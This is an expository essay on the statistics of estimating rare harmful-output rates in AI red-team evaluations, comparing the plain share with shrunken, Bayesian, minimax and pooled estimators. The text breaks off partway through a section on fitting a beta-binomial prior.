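# Shrunken or unbiased estimates of rare harmful-output rates in AI safety evaluations

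## What a red-team pass rate estimates, and what bias and variance mean

Developers of large language models often test them for harmful behaviour by red teaming, in which people or other models write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The prompts and answers together make up a red-team sample. A judge (a person, a classifier or a second language model) labels each answer harmful or harmless. If x of n answers are harmful, the evaluator reports a harmful share of x/n, and the pass rate is 1 − x/n.

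When a model seldom fails, the failure count x is often 0, 1 or 2, so the observed share of failures varies considerably between samples. A shrunken estimate reduces this variation by pulling the observed share toward another value, such as the average over similar tests. This deliberately makes the estimate off target on average, but it can still be closer to the true rate than the observed share is. The tradeoff is awkward in safety work because pulling a high share down toward an average may also hide the one kind of request on which the model is dangerous.

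For now, evaluations usually report the plain proportion. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an "attack success rate", the proportion of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Developers tend to report the proportion of refusals or harmless responses instead. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt built to get past a model's refusals), against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports "harmless response rates" for its Claude Opus 5.

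### The quantity behind the share

A share describes the answers the evaluator collected, but readers want to know about answers nobody has collected yet. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of the treated patients survived three years. That figure is a fact about those patients, and the doctors want to know about the next ones. The observed share estimates a probability, which is defined only once someone has specified which attacks count, what counts as success and under what conditions the model runs.

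The harmful-output rate, p, is the probability that the judge labels the model's answer harmful when the evaluator draws a prompt from a stated set. The pass rate estimates 1 − p.

Every part of that definition can change the measured rate. OpenAI tests its models on challenging requests taken from production traffic and from adversarial human red-teaming, and the rate on such prompts can be far from the rate in ordinary use. The system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) also matters. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai than with bare programmatic access. The judge matters a great deal too, and no later calculation with x and n can correct for a bad one. On the same 520 answers from one Llama-3 model, two of the judges that Wan and colleagues tried gave rates of 1.9% and 7.7%.

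The quantity a red-team pass rate estimates depends on the number of attempts at each prompt. If a prompt draws a harmful answer with probability q on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries, called the at-least-one risk, is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack got 392 attempts at each prompt and the other got one. At q = 1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1% with one attempt but about 98% with 392, so the comparison was between two different quantities.

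In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Some of that rise could come from the judge, since a judge that mislabels one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Still, a low rate of harmful single answers is compatible with a high risk of at least one harmful answer across many samples.

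For x/n to estimate p, the evaluator also has to fix the set of prompts without looking at the results. A red team that keeps searching until it finds a failure shows that p is above zero but learns little about its size. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between finding a failure and estimating its probability.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

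An estimator is a rule for turning a sample into an estimate. "Report x/n" is one such rule, and so is "report 1% whatever the sample", though it is a poor one.

A rule can be judged by how its estimates would behave if the whole test were repeated many times, each time with fresh prompts from the same set. The estimate T would vary between runs, with a long-run average of μ. The bias is μ − p, the difference between the average estimate and the true rate. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from μ, so it measures how much they scatter, not how close they are to p. An unbiased estimator has zero bias at every possible value of p, which is a strong requirement because the evaluator does not know p.

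Mean squared error, or MSE, is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It splits in two lines. Write the error as T − p = (T − μ) + (μ − p), square it and take averages:

average of (T − p)² = average of (T − μ)² + 2(μ − p) × average of (T − μ) + (μ − p)²

= variance + bias²

The middle term drops out because T − μ averages zero.

The estimate x/n is unbiased because x averages np over many samples. Its MSE therefore equals its variance, p(1 − p)/n. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the typical error (the square root of the MSE) is about one percentage point, as large as the rate itself. The rule that always reports 1% has no variance, so its error is all bias, which is zero if p is 1% and four percentage points if p is 5%.

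The variance formula p(1 − p)/n assumes that the prompts are independent draws. Fifty rewordings of one jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the true variance of x/n larger than the formula gives. Squared error also penalizes estimating a 3% rate as 1% as much as estimating it as 5%, though a safety evaluator may not consider those errors equally bad.

### Why the plain share is the textbook answer

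No rule has the smallest MSE at every p, because for each value of p there is a constant rule that is exactly right. If the true rate is 1%, for example, always reporting 1% has zero error. Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, describe this difficulty and one way around it, which is to consider only unbiased rules. This excludes the constant rules, and among those that remain there is often a single rule with the least variance at every p, called the minimum-variance unbiased estimator (MVUE). For one rate, the MVUE is x/n.

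The argument has two steps, and neither needs much machinery.

If 3 of 100 answers are harmful, every arrangement of those three among the hundred positions is equally likely, whether the true rate p is 1% or 30%. Once the evaluator knows the count, the order adds no information about p, so the count is called a sufficient statistic. An estimator that uses only the first answer, giving 100% if it is harmful and 0% if not, is unbiased because it gives 100% with probability p, but it is useless. Averaging its estimates over all orderings of n answers with the same harmful count x gives x/n, because the first answer is harmful in that fraction of the orderings. Rao and Blackwell showed that averaging any unbiased estimator in this way produces an unbiased estimator that depends only on x and has the same or lower variance.

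Every unbiased starting rule leads to the same end point, x/n. Suppose two rules depend only on x and both average p, whatever p is. Their difference then averages zero at every p. That average is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, and such a polynomial can have more than n roots only if it is zero everywhere, so the two rules must agree at every count from 0 to n. This property of the count is called completeness. It makes x/n the only unbiased rule based on x alone, and every other unbiased rule improves to it or ties with it. This is the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem applied to a single rate, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bernoulli experiment* gives the same conclusion.

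Calling x/n the minimum-variance unbiased estimator (MVUE) of p means only that it has the lowest variance among unbiased estimators. Lehmann and Scheffé call unbiasedness "intuitively rather appealing" but concede in their introduction that it is "rather difficult to justify" within a fully systematic statistics. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University give a case where an MVUE is a poor choice. The quantity p(1 − p) can never exceed 1/4, but its MVUE sometimes does, and capping the estimate at 1/4 introduces bias while lowering the MSE at every p. For p itself, no estimator has a smaller MSE than x/n at every rate, so a biased estimator that does better at some rates must do worse at others.

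### Shrinking toward a prior mean

The biased rule that matters most here is

(x + s·m)/(n + s)

where m is the prior mean, the value toward which the estimate moves, and s is the prior strength. One can read the formula as bookkeeping. Before the test, the evaluator writes down s imaginary answers, a fraction m of them harmful, and then pools them with the n real ones. With s = 0 the rule is x/n again. As s grows the data count for less and less.

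Random's *Bayesian Estimation*, a chapter of an online probability text, derives the rule from Bayes' theorem. It describes the evaluator's beliefs about p before the test with a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has parameters a and b. After x harmful answers in n, the mean of the updated distribution is (a + x)/(a + b + n), which is the formula above with a = s·m and b = s(1 − m). This is a weighted average of the prior mean m, with weight s/(n + s), and the observed share x/n, with weight n/(n + s).

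The variance of the shrunken estimate is that of x/n multiplied by (n/(n + s))², so with 100 real answers and 100 imaginary ones it falls to a quarter. The bias is s(m − p)/(n + s), so the estimate is too low on average for categories whose true rate is above m and too high for those below it. With m = 1% and the same sample sizes, a category with a true failure rate of 5% gets an estimate of 3% on average.

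### Twenty categories, two thousand answers

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 20 categories of harm, with 100 prompts in each and one answer per prompt. The judge finds 20 of the 2,000 answers harmful, or 1%. The last column of the table uses this overall share as m and sets the strength, s, to 100 only to make the arithmetic easy.

| Number of categories | Harmful answers in 100 | x/n | Shrunken estimate (m = 1%, s = 100) |
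|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 3 | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

The plain share of harmful answers gives an estimated rate of 5% for the worst category and 0% for ten others. Hardly anyone would take the zeros literally, because a category with a true rate of 1% produces no harmful answers in 100 about 37% of the time. If all twenty categories had that rate, the evaluator should expect about seven with no harmful answers.

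A clean result is even less informative when the true rate is lower. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 100 answers contains no harmful ones about 90% of the time, and the evaluator reports 0%. About 9% of the time it contains exactly one, and the evaluator reports 1%, ten times the true rate. The plain share is correct on average but never in a single sample, because 100 answers can only produce whole percentages. A clean result also does little to distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, at which the sample is clean 99% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

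Such small rates matter when a model receives many queries. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model receiving a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will produce about one harmful output a day. If a million prompts a day resembled the red-team set, a rate of 0.1% would mean about a thousand harmful outputs a day.

Whether the evaluator should publish 5% or 3% for the worst category, and 0% or 0.5% for the clean ones, depends partly on what the reader will do with the figure. Someone deciding whether to hold back a release needs to know whether any category exceeds a limit, and an estimate pulled toward the average might miss one that does. Someone forecasting harmful answers across the whole service would prefer calibrated estimates, meaning that the categories given 3% have true rates that average 3%. It remains an open question which estimate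 to report for each use, and how much an evaluator must already know about m and s before the shrunken one can be trusted at all.

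## The mathematics of one rare rate: when a biased estimate has the smaller error

For a single category of harm, we can calculate exactly how much an evaluator must know about m and s. The answer depends on the true rate, which the evaluator is trying to learn, but the calculation still shows how good a guess has to be and how much error a bad one adds.

### The condition for beating the plain share

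Adding the variance of the shrunken estimate (x + s·m)/(n + s) to its squared bias gives

MSE = [n·p(1 − p) + s²(m − p)²] / (n + s)²

To find where the shrunken estimate does better, require this to be smaller than the plain share's MSE, p(1 − p)/n, multiply both sides by n(n + s)² and cancel the term n²p(1 − p), which appears on each side:

n·s²(m − p)² < p(1 − p)(2ns + s²)

Dividing by n·s² leaves

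(m − p)² < p(1 − p)(2/s + 1/n)

The shrunken estimate therefore has the smaller error when the prior mean m is close enough to the true rate p. This condition is easier to meet when the pull toward m is weak (small s) or the sample is small (small n). It is harder to meet when the event is rare, because p(1 − p) is then nearly zero and m must fall within a narrow band around p.

A weak enough pull toward any target, however poor, reduces the error, since 2/s grows without limit as s shrinks. The best strength for a given target is p(1 − p)/(m − p)². Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, derives the equivalent rule for a general mean and calls it the "oracle estimator", because only an oracle could supply the true value it requires. If m is 1% and the true rate is 5%, the best strength is about 30 imaginary answers. With 100 real answers, the shrunken estimate improves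 on x/n at any strength up to about 84 and does worse beyond that.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, derive the same condition for a normal prior in regression and express it as a limit on the sample size. If the prior mean is close enough to the truth, the prior helps at every n. Otherwise, it helps only up to a crossover sample size. Pulling the estimate toward 1% with strength 100 reduces the error for any number of prompts if the true rate is 3%, but only up to 73 prompts if the rate is 5% and 14 if it is 10%. So if the evaluator guessed the rate wrongly, a prior strength that reduces error in a small pilot can increase it in the full evaluation.

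### Smoothing toward one half

Evaluators who are uneasy about reporting 0% can use a default prior that seems to assume almost nothing. The uniform prior gives every rate from 0 to 1 the same weight. It has m = 1/2 and s = 2, so the estimate is (x + 1)/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, adds half an imaginary harmful answer and half an imaginary harmless one, so the estimate is (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). After 0 harmful answers in 100, the two estimates are 0.98% and 0.50%.

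With a hundred real answers, the uniform prior adds only two imaginary ones, yet its estimate has a larger MSE than x/n whenever the true rate is below about 14.6%. For the Jeffreys prior, the threshold is about 9.1%. Both priors pull the estimate toward one half, which is far from any rare rate. At a true rate of 1%, the uniform prior's MSE is 1.9 times that of x/n, and at 0.1% it is more than ten times as large. Generic smoothing therefore performs worst, relative to x/n, on the rare events that tempt people to use it.

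Some AI evaluators favour the uniform prior for small samples. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, recommends it partly because the usual normal approximation gives invalid intervals, including intervals of zero width, as happens when the count is zero. The paper also proves that the uniform prior ranks models in the same order as the plain average. Both points are consistent with the arithmetic above, because the uniform prior can give a sensible interval and keep the same ranking while still giving a poor estimate of how often a rare harm occurs.

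The prior adds more error when the evaluator applies it separately to small pieces of the data. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a scheme in which every prompt has its own rate and its own Beta prior, and the evaluator averages the rates over prompts. Suppose someone ran such a scheme with uniform priors, 100 prompts and five answers per prompt. A prompt with no harmful answers would get an estimate of 1/7, or 14%. If all 500 answers were harmless, the average over prompts would also be 14%. Pooling the answers and applying the same prior once would give 0.2%.

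### A pull toward an informed guess

The twenty-category example used m = 1% and s = 100. With 100 prompts, that pull gives a smaller MSE than x/n when the true rate is between about 0.2% and 4.6%, a range that spans more than a factor of twenty. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the bias is zero and the MSE is a quarter of that of x/n.

Outside the range, shrinkage can increase the error by much more than it reduces it inside the range. At a true rate of 10%, the shrunken estimate averages 5.5% and its MSE is 2.5 times that of x/n. With these settings, the ratio of the two MSEs is never below a quarter, but it reaches 24 at a true rate of 50%. The increase in MSE at a true rate of 10% is about 18 times the reduction at 1%.

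The result therefore depends heavily on where the 1% came from. An evaluator might take it from an earlier version of the model, from a published figure for a similar one, or from the other categories in the same test. The last option means fitting the prior to data, and it takes more than one rate. An evaluator could also ask a language model. Zou and Liu tried this for regression coefficients, a different problem but one where they could check the answers. On 18 problems that they selected by a fixed rule, centring the prior on the model's guesses helped on six and hurt on four, so a plausible-sounding guess can evidently be worse than a bland default.

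The test itself would expose a bad guess about the rate of a common harm, but mostly not about a rare one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possible rates. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would now give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. That clean run would therefore give two evaluators with those rates as their prior means little reason to change their minds. Fewer prompts are needed at higher rates, where 138 clean prompts halve the odds on a rate of 1% against one of 0.5%.

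Kaur also points out that rescoring or aggregating a result cannot add to the evidence in it, and this applies to shrinkage. When the shrunken estimate has a quarter of the error, the improvement comes from the evaluator's knowledge that the rate was near 1%, not from any extra evidence in the hundred answers. If the evaluator was wrong about the rate, a small clean sample cannot correct the mistake. Razzaghi (2002), in *On the Estimation of Binomial Success Probability With Zero Occurrence in Sample*, relays a warning from the statistical literature that informative priors risk "disastrous performance when their informative content is in error".

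### Always reporting zero

The extreme case of shrinkage is to ignore the sample and report 0% every time. Rasmusen calls this the "zero estimator". Its variance is zero and its bias is −p, so its MSE is p². It beats x/n when

p² < p(1 − p)/n, that is, when p < 1/(n + 1)

With 100 prompts, the threshold is a true rate of 0.99%. Below that rate, an estimate of zero made without running any prompts has a smaller mean squared error (MSE) than the unbiased estimate from all 100. At a true rate of 0.1%, its MSE is about a tenth as large.

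The table gives the MSE of four biased rules at n = 100, divided by the MSE of x/n. Values below 1 mean the biased rule has the smaller error.

| True rate | Uniform prior (m = 50%, s = 2) | Jeffreys prior (m = 50%, s = 1) | Informed pull (m = 1%, s = 100) | Always 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 3% | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 5.3 |
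| 10% | 1.03 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 11 |

Fixed estimates other than zero can also beat the sample mean. Rasmusen's "seventeen estimator" is always 17, and it beats the sample mean whenever the data are noisy enough relative to the distance between 17 and the truth. The gain comes from depending less on the data. With 100 prompts, a fixed estimate of 1% beats x/n for true rates between about 0.4% and 2.6%.

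Rasmusen also raises the obvious objection that nobody knows whether the true value is close to the chosen constant. One reply is that nobody knows it is far away either, so the objection does not make the sample mean best. Another is that people often have a rough idea of the size of what they are measuring. That is fair, but in a safety evaluation the rough idea usually comes from earlier models that behaved well, and the purpose of the test is to find out whether the new one does too.

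An evaluator who chose rules purely by squared error, and who believed that most harms were rare, would report that all of them were absent. For rare harms, this report would be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but it would be uninformative, because a model that failed 40% of the time would get the same one.

Measuring error relative to the rate makes the problem easier to see. The typical error of x/n as a fraction of p is

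√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np))

With 100 answers, the relative error is 30% at a true rate of 10%, about 100% at 1%, and 316% at 0.1%. The absolute error falls from 3 percentage points to 0.3 over the same range, which looks like improving precision even though the error grows relative to the rate. An evaluator would need about 100,000 answers to reduce the relative error to 10% at a true rate of 0.1%.

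Always reporting zero still has a smaller error than the plain share, x/n, when p is below 1/(n + 1) if we use relative error, because at any given p this divides both rules' errors by the same number. Always reporting zero also has the smaller worst relative error. It is off by exactly 100% at every rate, whereas the relative error of x/n grows without limit as p approaches zero. No rule can keep its worst relative error below 100%, because when p is tiny nearly every sample is clean, and the report after a clean sample is either zero or far too high.

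The problem comes from treating an underestimate and an overestimate of the same size as equally bad. Someone who considers underestimates worse needs a loss function that penalizes them more. Otherwise, the only remedy when a harm is very rare is to collect much more data or to sample in a way that makes the harm appear more often.

### Admissibility and the worst case

Every rule has the smaller error at some p, so statisticians have looked for ways to eliminate bad rules without knowing p. The mildest is to require admissibility. A rule is admissible if no other rule has an MSE at least as low at every p and lower at some p.

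The plain share, x/n, passes this test. When squared error is divided by p(1 − p), the variance of a single answer, x/n scores exactly 1/n at every rate. It also has the lowest average score when every p between 0 and 1 gets equal weight, as Hoff (2013) notes in passing in *Minimax estimation*. If some other rule were never worse than x/n and sometimes better, its average would be lower, which is impossible. Rescaling cannot change which of two rules has the smaller error at a given p, so the conclusion also holds for ordinary MSE. Hodges and Lehmann, in *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, prove the same result from a lower bound on the variance of any estimator.

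Admissibility counts in favour of the plain share, but only weakly, because many other rules are also admissible. In *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, Skibinsky and Rukhin (1989) give the general form of an admissible rule, which they credit to Johnson (1971). The estimate is 0 for all counts up to some cutoff, 1 for all counts from some higher cutoff, and a kind of Bayesian average in between. If the lower cutoff equals the sample size, the estimate is always 0, so a rule that ignores the data can be admissible. The uniform-prior and Jeffreys estimates are admissible too, as is the pull toward 1%.

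A stricter standard is to choose the rule whose largest MSE, over all possible values of p, is as small as possible. Such a rule is called minimax. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, dropped the customary restriction to unbiased estimates and worked out minimax rules for a number of problems. For a single rate the minimax rule is

(x + √n/2) / (n + √n)

The minimax estimate, which has the smallest worst-case MSE, is the shrunken estimate with m = 1/2 and s = √n. When m = 1/2, the numerator of the MSE formula is s²/4 + (n − s²)p(1 − p). Setting s² = n removes p, so the MSE is 1/[4(1 + √n)²] whatever the true rate is. This estimate also has the lowest possible average MSE over its own prior. An estimate with a smaller worst-case MSE would have a smaller MSE at every p, and therefore a smaller average, which is impossible.

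This protection is a very poor choice when the harm is rare. After 0 harmful answers in 100, the minimax rule reports 4.5%. Its typical error is 4.5 percentage points at every true rate, while that of x/n is largest at a true rate of 50%, where it reaches 5 points. The minimax rule therefore lowers the worst-case error by only half a point, but at a true rate of 1% its MSE is 21 times that of x/n. It beats x/n only for true rates between about 29% and 71%, and Hoff notes that this range narrows as the sample grows.

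The minimax estimate also depends on how one scores errors. If squared error is divided by p(1 − p), the minimax estimate is x/n. Hodges and Lehmann remark that squared error is the classical choice "primarily for reasons of convenience", so there is no deep reason to prefer the unweighted version, which gives 4.5%.

Razzaghi, however, describes an example in which the higher estimate seemed better. In an experiment on birth defects in mice, none of the 98 cases in the lowest-dose group had a cleft palate, although 1% of the untreated controls did. The Jeffreys prior gives an estimate of 0.5% for the lowest-dose group, and the minimax rule gives 4.6%, about nine times as high. Razzaghi narrowed this range by fitting a curve to all the dose groups, which put the rate at the lowest dose at 2.2%, with a 95% interval from 1.0% to 4.6%. The Jeffreys estimate fell below the interval, and the minimax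 estimate was at its upper limit. Razzaghi does not recommend either rule for general use.

### When readers combine reports

The best argument for unbiased estimates is that readers compare and average published safety evaluations. Over many reports, random errors cancel but a shared bias remains.

Suppose a hundred teams each test the same model on 100 fresh prompts from the same set, and the true rate is 5%. If every team reports x/n, the reports average 5%, and the standard error of that average is about 0.2 percentage points. If every team shrinks toward 1% with strength 100, the reports average 3%, with a standard error of about 0.1. This second average is about 18 standard errors below the true rate, so a reader who relied on its small standard error would be confident in a wrong figure.

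On a single report, the shrunken estimate's MSE was only 9% larger than that of the plain share, x/n. When a hundred reports are averaged, it is 84 times as large. Averaging can also reverse the comparison when the shrunken estimate has the smaller MSE on each individual report. At a true rate of 3%, its MSE is 59% of the plain share's. The average of two shrunken estimates still has a smaller MSE than the average of two plain shares, but with three reports its MSE is larger, and with a hundred it is about 35 times as large.

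Zou and Liu prove a general version of this. If estimates share a fixed bias and someone pools them as though their errors were independent, the pooled value converges to a wrong value while its stated uncertainty keeps shrinking. They call this "confidently wrong". In their experiments, which used language models as a source of priors, the errors of repeated draws had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, and averaging 20 draws was no more accurate than using one.

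Some published school test scores carry this kind of bias. *The Measurement of Student Ability in Modern Assessment Systems* (Jacob and Rothstein, 2016) examines the NAEP, a national assessment of American pupils whose scoring method draws on group averages. If a black student and a white student give identical answers, the black student's reported ability is lower, because black students score lower on average. Researchers who reuse the scores can get biased results. Similarly, if a safety evaluator shrank each developer's results toward that developer's past record, two models that gave identical answers would receive different harmful-output rates if their developers' records differed.

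The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *There's no such thing as unbiased estimation* (2015) that nobody studying a real question gets to choose between a safe unbiased estimate and a risky biased one, because every available estimate is biased. If all hundred red teams use the same over-sensitive judge, or prompts that leave out the same kind of attack, their plain shares will agree closely on a wrong number. Errors also fail to cancel if teams publish only their reassuring results. But shrinkage removes none of these errors and adds another, which a reader cannot see in the final percentage.

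A better reply is that the team can publish the counts alongside the estimate. The trouble with averaging the shrunken reports is that each of them contains the same 100 imaginary answers, so the average gives the prior a weight of 10,000 answers when the teams had only one guess between them. A reader with the counts can add up the real answers, about 500 harmful ones in 10,000, and apply the prior once:

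(500 + 1)/(10,000 + 100) = 4.96%

At that sample size, the prior rightly has almost no effect. Someone reading a single report can still use the shrunken figure, and someone combining reports loses nothing.

If a report gives the shrunken estimate T together with n, m and s, a reader can also recover the observed share, which is [(n + s)T − s·m]/n. For the category with a shrunken estimate of 3%, this is (200 × 3% − 100 × 1%)/100 = 5%. Animal breeders routinely do the same with their estimates of an animal's genetic merit, which are shrunk by an amount that depends on how much information there is on each animal. Garrick, Taylor and Fernando (2009), in *Deregressing estimated breeding values and weighting information for genomic regression analyses*, show that these estimates should be "deregressed" before reuse, which means dividing each by its reliability to undo the shrinkage. They also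 advise removing the contribution of the parents' average, since an animal with no records of its own adds no information beyond what its parents supply, and then weighting each figure by the information behind it.

The breeders' method works because they know how reliable each estimate is. A reader who sees only "3%" cannot tell whether it means 3 harmful answers in 100 or 5 in 100 shrunk toward 1%. The plain share also needs to be reported with its counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding convention does not show that the count was zero, since 4 harmful answers in 1,000 also round to 0%.

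## The mathematics of many rates at once: what pooling gains and which categories it misjudges

With a single rare rate, the evaluator has almost no data for choosing a prior mean or a prior strength. Twenty rates provide more, because the spread of the observed shares gives some information about the spread of the true rates. Pooling means using data from all the categories to estimate each category's rate. In one famous problem, pooling reduces the total error whatever the true values are, but estimating harmful-output rates is a different kind of problem.

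### Stein's paradox

Suppose there are k unknown means, θ₁ to θₖ, and one measurement Xᵢ of each, with normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own measurement. The expected total squared error is then k, one unit per mean. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that with three or more means, another rule has a smaller expected total at every possible set of true values. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for one. Pick any guesses μᵢ in advance, add up the squared distances S = Σ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)², and estimate each mean by

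μᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(Xᵢ − μᵢ)

If the guesses are exactly right, the expected total error is 2 instead of k. The further the true values are from the guesses, the closer the expected total error gets to k, but it never reaches k.

The rule works because measurement error makes the measurements more spread out than the means. On average, error adds 1 to each squared distance (Xᵢ − μᵢ)², so S exceeds the true total by about k. The formula therefore shrinks the estimates heavily when S is close to k, because most of the spread is then noise, and hardly at all when S is much larger.

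The means need not be related. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, repeat an example in which a statistician adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to a list of baseball players' batting averages, and shrinking them all together still lowers the expected total error. The guarantee covers only that total, and for every individual mean there are true values at which shrinking increases the error of its estimate.

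Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the method on 18 real players. They pulled each player's average from his first 45 times at bat in 1970 toward the group's average, then compared the results with the rest of the season. This reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that gave the averages nearly equal variances, and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players. Pulling toward the group's own average requires at least four means, and k − 3 replaces k − 2 in the formula.

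### Why pass rates get no such guarantee

The harmful share of 100 answers can take only 101 values, whereas a normal measurement can take infinitely many. Gutmann (1982), in *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space*, proved that when the possible values are finite, estimates that are admissible separately are also admissible for their total error. The plain share x/n is admissible for one rate, so no pooled rule for twenty rates can have a total error at least as low as that of the plain shares for every set of true rates and lower for some.

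To sketch the reason, suppose some rival rule never has a larger total error than the plain shares. If all twenty true rates are zero, every answer is harmless and the plain shares are exactly right. The rival rule must therefore also give zero for all twenty rates when the sample contains no harmful answers.

If one category has a rate p above zero and the other nineteen stay at zero, the plain shares make errors only in that category. The rival has to do at least as well there, at every p, without adding errors elsewhere. Since x/n is admissible for a single rate, the rival can do this only by reporting x/n for that category and zero for the others.

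The argument then frees two categories, then three, and so on up to twenty, treating true rates of 100% like zeros. At each stage, the earlier stages have fixed the rival's estimates for samples in which one of the freed categories is entirely harmless or entirely harmful. On the remaining samples, the plain shares alone have the smallest average error under a prior that weights each rate by 1/[p(1 − p)], so the rival must match them there too. After finitely many stages, the rival is identical to the plain shares. Brown (1981), in *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems With Finite Sample Spaces*, describes a general stepwise construction of this kind.

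The normal problem is an exception because its sample means correspond to a flat prior over an infinite line, which is not a proper probability distribution. Mandelbaum and Shepp, in *Admissibility as a Touchstone*, note that using a proper prior for each normal mean does give an admissible set of estimates.

The second stage of the argument is the worrying one for safety work because it covers the case of one dangerous category among nineteen harmless ones. If the dangerous category has a true rate of 5% and the evaluator pulls all twenty shares toward their overall average with strength 100, the expected total squared error is about 54% larger than that of the plain shares.

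Gutmann's theorem still allows pooling to lower total error substantially for particular sets of rates. Pooling more than halved the total error for batting averages, which are also shares of a finite number of attempts. But an evaluator who shrinks pass rates is relying on an assumption about how the true rates are distributed. Averaging the one-rate condition over categories shows what that assumption is. With 100 prompts per category, a mean rate of 1% and a strength of 100, shrinkage lowers the expected total error if the root-mean-square distance of the true rates from the mean is less than about 1.7 percentage points.

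### A universal gain that halves every rate

When harmful answers are rare, the count in each category nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events and has a variance equal to its mean. A Poisson count has no upper limit, so the set of possible samples is infinite and Gutmann's theorem does not apply. Clevenson and Zidek found a rule in 1975 that beats the plain counts at every set of true means, provided there are at least two and one divides each squared error by the true mean. Stoltenberg and Hjort (2019), in *Multivariate Estimation of Poisson Parameters*, give its form. If Yᵢ is the count in category i and Z is the total count, the estimate is

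(1 − (k − 1)/(k − 1 + Z)) Yᵢ = Z/(Z + k − 1) × Yᵢ

A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Multiply every count by the same factor c. In a category with mean θ, the variance is c²θ and the squared bias is (1 − c)²θ², so after division by θ the error is c² + (1 − c)²θ. Summed over the categories, this is

c²k + (1 − c)²γ

where γ is the total of the means. It makes no difference how that total is divided among the categories. The best factor is γ/(γ + k), and the Clevenson–Zidek rule estimates it by putting the observed total in place of γ, with k − 1 in place of k.

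In the twenty-category example, Z = 20 and k = 20, so the factor is 20/39, or about 0.51. The worst category falls from 5% to 2.6%, the categories at 1% fall to 0.5%, and those at 0% stay there. The overall rate also falls, from 1% to 0.51%. This is hard to defend because the 1% figure comes from 2,000 answers, and the new figure is about 2.2 standard errors below it.

Clevenson and Zidek's own test had the same problem. They estimated 36 small oil-well discovery rates whose true values they knew. Their rule cut the weighted error from 39.26 to 14.33, but its estimates added up to only 12.97 discoveries. The true total was 26.98, and the plain counts added up to 29.

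This happens because the rule's score divides the squared error by the true rate. With rates measured in harmful answers per 100, reporting 1 when the truth is 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.9²/0.1 = 8.1, while reporting 0 when the truth is 5 gives 5²/5 = 5. Under this score, exaggerating a nearly harmless category is worse than reporting the dangerous one as completely safe. I can't see a safety team accepting that, so the rule's universal gain is of little use to them.

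Stoltenberg and Hjort correct the total by adding a penalty for errors in it, weighted by a new constant c (unrelated to the factor above). This replaces Z with (1 + c)Z in the multiplying factor. With c = 9, the estimate for the worst category in the example is 4.6% and the estimated total rises from 10.3 to 18.3 harmful answers, but most of the shrinkage is lost.

### Fitting the prior to the twenty categories

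Pulling toward the group average avoids the problem with the total, because the high estimates fall by as much as the low ones rise. The usual way to choose how far to pull is to fit a beta-binomial model, which assumes that each category's rate comes from a Beta distribution with mean m and strength s, and that its harmful count is binomial given that rate. The evaluator can find m and s by matching the model's mean and variance to those of the observed counts.

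The mean is easy: m is the overall share, 1%, or one harmful answer per category.

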